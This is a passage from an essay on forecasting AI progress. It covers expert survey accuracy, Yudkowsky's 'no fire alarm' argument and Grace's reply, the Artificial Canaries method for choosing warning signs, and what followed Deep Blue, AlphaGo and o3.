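A mathematician's conceded bet gives the last row some support. In March 2025 Litt, who questioned the terms of Marcus's bet, was mocking inflated predictions about AI on social media, and the discussion led him to make a bet of his own. By August 2026 he had conceded it, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, and accepted that AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal. The median researcher of 2016 had expected this to become routine four decades later.

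These rows are a selection that makes the researchers look far too cautious. A median forecast should be too late about half the time, so a few early arrivals prove little. Patrick Levermore of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored the whole list in 2023. He judged that machines had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, compared with the roughly 9 that the forecasts implied. The researchers predicted the near future quite well. Their largest errors, at least in this selection, were about mathematics, which they put decades away. They were too optimistic about laundry, so the errors partly fit Moravec's paradox.

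The Go question shows how a survey can rule out a specialised route to a milestone in advance. AlphaGo had already beaten Lee Sedol when the surveyed researchers answered, so Grace and colleagues asked about a machine that trains on only as many games as the best players have played. They estimated that Lee had played about 50,000 games and AlphaGo 100 million against itself. The limit excludes AlphaGo Zero, whose 29 million games were 580 times Lee's total, and even the first stage of AlphaGo's training, which used records of about 160,000 human games. A machine that met the limit would have to learn much more from each game, so a win would be better evidence of how well it learns. Metaculus's limit of 100 hours for *Montezuma's Revenge* serves the same purpose.

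Public figures have made the opposite mistake more often. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that tracks what it calls the loudest predictions, had settled five by early September and marked four as missed. The misses included claims that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. This sample is biased, because modest forecasts seldom make the news.

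Forecasts for general intelligence have also shifted quickly. When Grace's team surveyed researchers in 2022, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2060. A year later it was 2047. Only a real surprise could justify moving a well-founded estimate by 13 years in a single year, and the arrival of ChatGPT was a real surprise.

Recent forecasts still disagree by decades, partly because they concern different things. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* on when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions, said 2047. Digg reported that in November Shane Legg gave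 a provisional 65 per cent chance of minimal AGI, which he defines as roughly a typical person's performance at cognitive tasks, before 2028.

Both forecasts could be right, because a machine might match the typical person in 2027 and need another twenty years to beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and engineers at their own jobs. But the panel also answered before Astra reached nearly 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in September and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its forecast may be outdated.

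### Whether anything could serve as an alarm

Some people plan to take AGI seriously, and act on it, once a machine reaches a particular milestone. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this plan will not work.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported it. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent did. Yudkowsky explained that people look for a sign that it is acceptable to react, and a fire alarm gives them one. The alarm is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

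According to Yudkowsky, no event before AGI will do this. After every advance, respectable people will still be able to say that AGI is decades away, because they don't know what the last few years before it would look like. Even inventors have misjudged their own inventions. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew in 1903. Three years before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible.

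Yudkowsky also described asking a conference panel to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist said that machines would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas. That forecast seems to have held, but only narrowly, since RoBERTa passed 90 per cent in 2019. A more recent claim held for less time. In *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, Harvey (March 2026) wrote that AI could not work out an unfamiliar app by poking at it, "At all." By September, Astra was doing something very similar in ARC-AGI-3.

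Katja Grace, who led the expert surveys, replied in *Beyond fire alarms* (2021). She doubted that embarrassment explains most of the inaction. Someone in a smoky room may reasonably take other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. She also questioned the sharp line between an alarm and all other evidence. People often respond to a danger gradually, as the signs accumulate and others begin to speak up. Public statements and surveys of experts can partly serve as alarms, and people can produce more of them without waiting for an event.

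The release of Astra was a fair test of both views. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. On the day Jensen Huang declared AGI had arrived, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes both applause and doubt, with Marcus asking whether Huang, as the head of a chip company, had a financial incentive to say AGI had arrived.

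A company's president announced AGI and started an argument about definitions, which supports Yudkowsky's view that no event would produce agreement. But the chief scientist called for slowdowns before the argument ended, which is closer to what Grace described.

### Choosing a warning sign

*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) describes a method for experts to identify warning signs in advance. It is named after the canaries that coal miners once carried underground, which collapsed before the bad air harmed the miners. Experts first list the abilities they think a future system, such as one with human-level intelligence, would need. They then draw a map with an arrow from each ability to the others that depend on it. Finally, they look for abilities with many outgoing arrows, because progress there could lead to rapid progress elsewhere.

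For example, suppose that experts agree on these dependencies:

| Ability | Other abilities that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Storing and updating memories | Learning on the job, managing long projects, keeping a story consistent |
| Learning on the job | Running a shop |
| Playing chess | None |

Memory is the best warning sign on this invented map because it supports three abilities directly and running a shop indirectly. Chess supports no other ability, so a win at chess would not be a sign that any other ability is coming, however hard chess is.

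When Cremer and Whittlestone applied the method to human-level intelligence, their candidate warning signs included flexible memory and the ability to form symbol-like representations. Both were relevant to Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. Its score rose sharply when the harness preserved its reasoning, and it wrote itself compact symbolic notes about each game. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is. The evidence on memory is also limited, since remembering one game is much easier than remembering months of work.

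The map's accuracy depends on the experts who draw it. Newell's 1973 list of the abilities behind human chess was in effect such a map, and Deep Blue won by a method that wasn't on it. A company can also train a model on the test used to measure an important ability, which would trigger the warning without real progress in that ability. Cremer and Whittlestone's method therefore works best if researchers keep updating the map and measure each ability in several ways.

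### What followed chess, Go and ARC-AGI-1

Deep Blue's defeat of Kasparov in 1997 was a poor warning sign of wider progress in AI. The following year, strong players could still give a Go program a 25-stone handicap and win. The advance that transformed the field came 15 years after Deep Blue's win, in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and it owed little to chess.

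AlphaGo was a better sign. After its win in 2016, DeepMind used deep learning for *StarCraft II* and for predicting the shapes of proteins. The protein work won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But neural networks had already been improving quickly for four years, and AlphaGo's success was partly a result of the trend it seemed to signal. It also didn't indicate that the next large advance would come from predicting text. The reinforcement learning that AlphaGo made famous, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts, became central to language models only with the reasoning models of 2024.

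The o3 model's pass on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024 was followed by the fastest and broadest progress of the three. AI reached the Olympiad gold standard within eight months and had beaten both later versions of ARC-AGI within two years. But not everyone took o3's result as a warning, and Litt was disputing predictions about AI three months later. A forecaster who had watched only ARC-AGI-1 would also have missed most of the earlier progress, because language models learned to write essays and programs while scoring 5 per cent or less on the puzzles.

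Three cases are too few for a rule, but they suggest that forecasters could check, soon after a machine passes a test, whether much the same method also does well at something else. Deep Blue only ever played chess. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero had learned chess and shogi within 21 months of Lee Sedol's defeat. On the day it announced o3, OpenAI also reported that the model scored about 25 per cent on FrontierMath, where earlier models had scored about 2 per cent.
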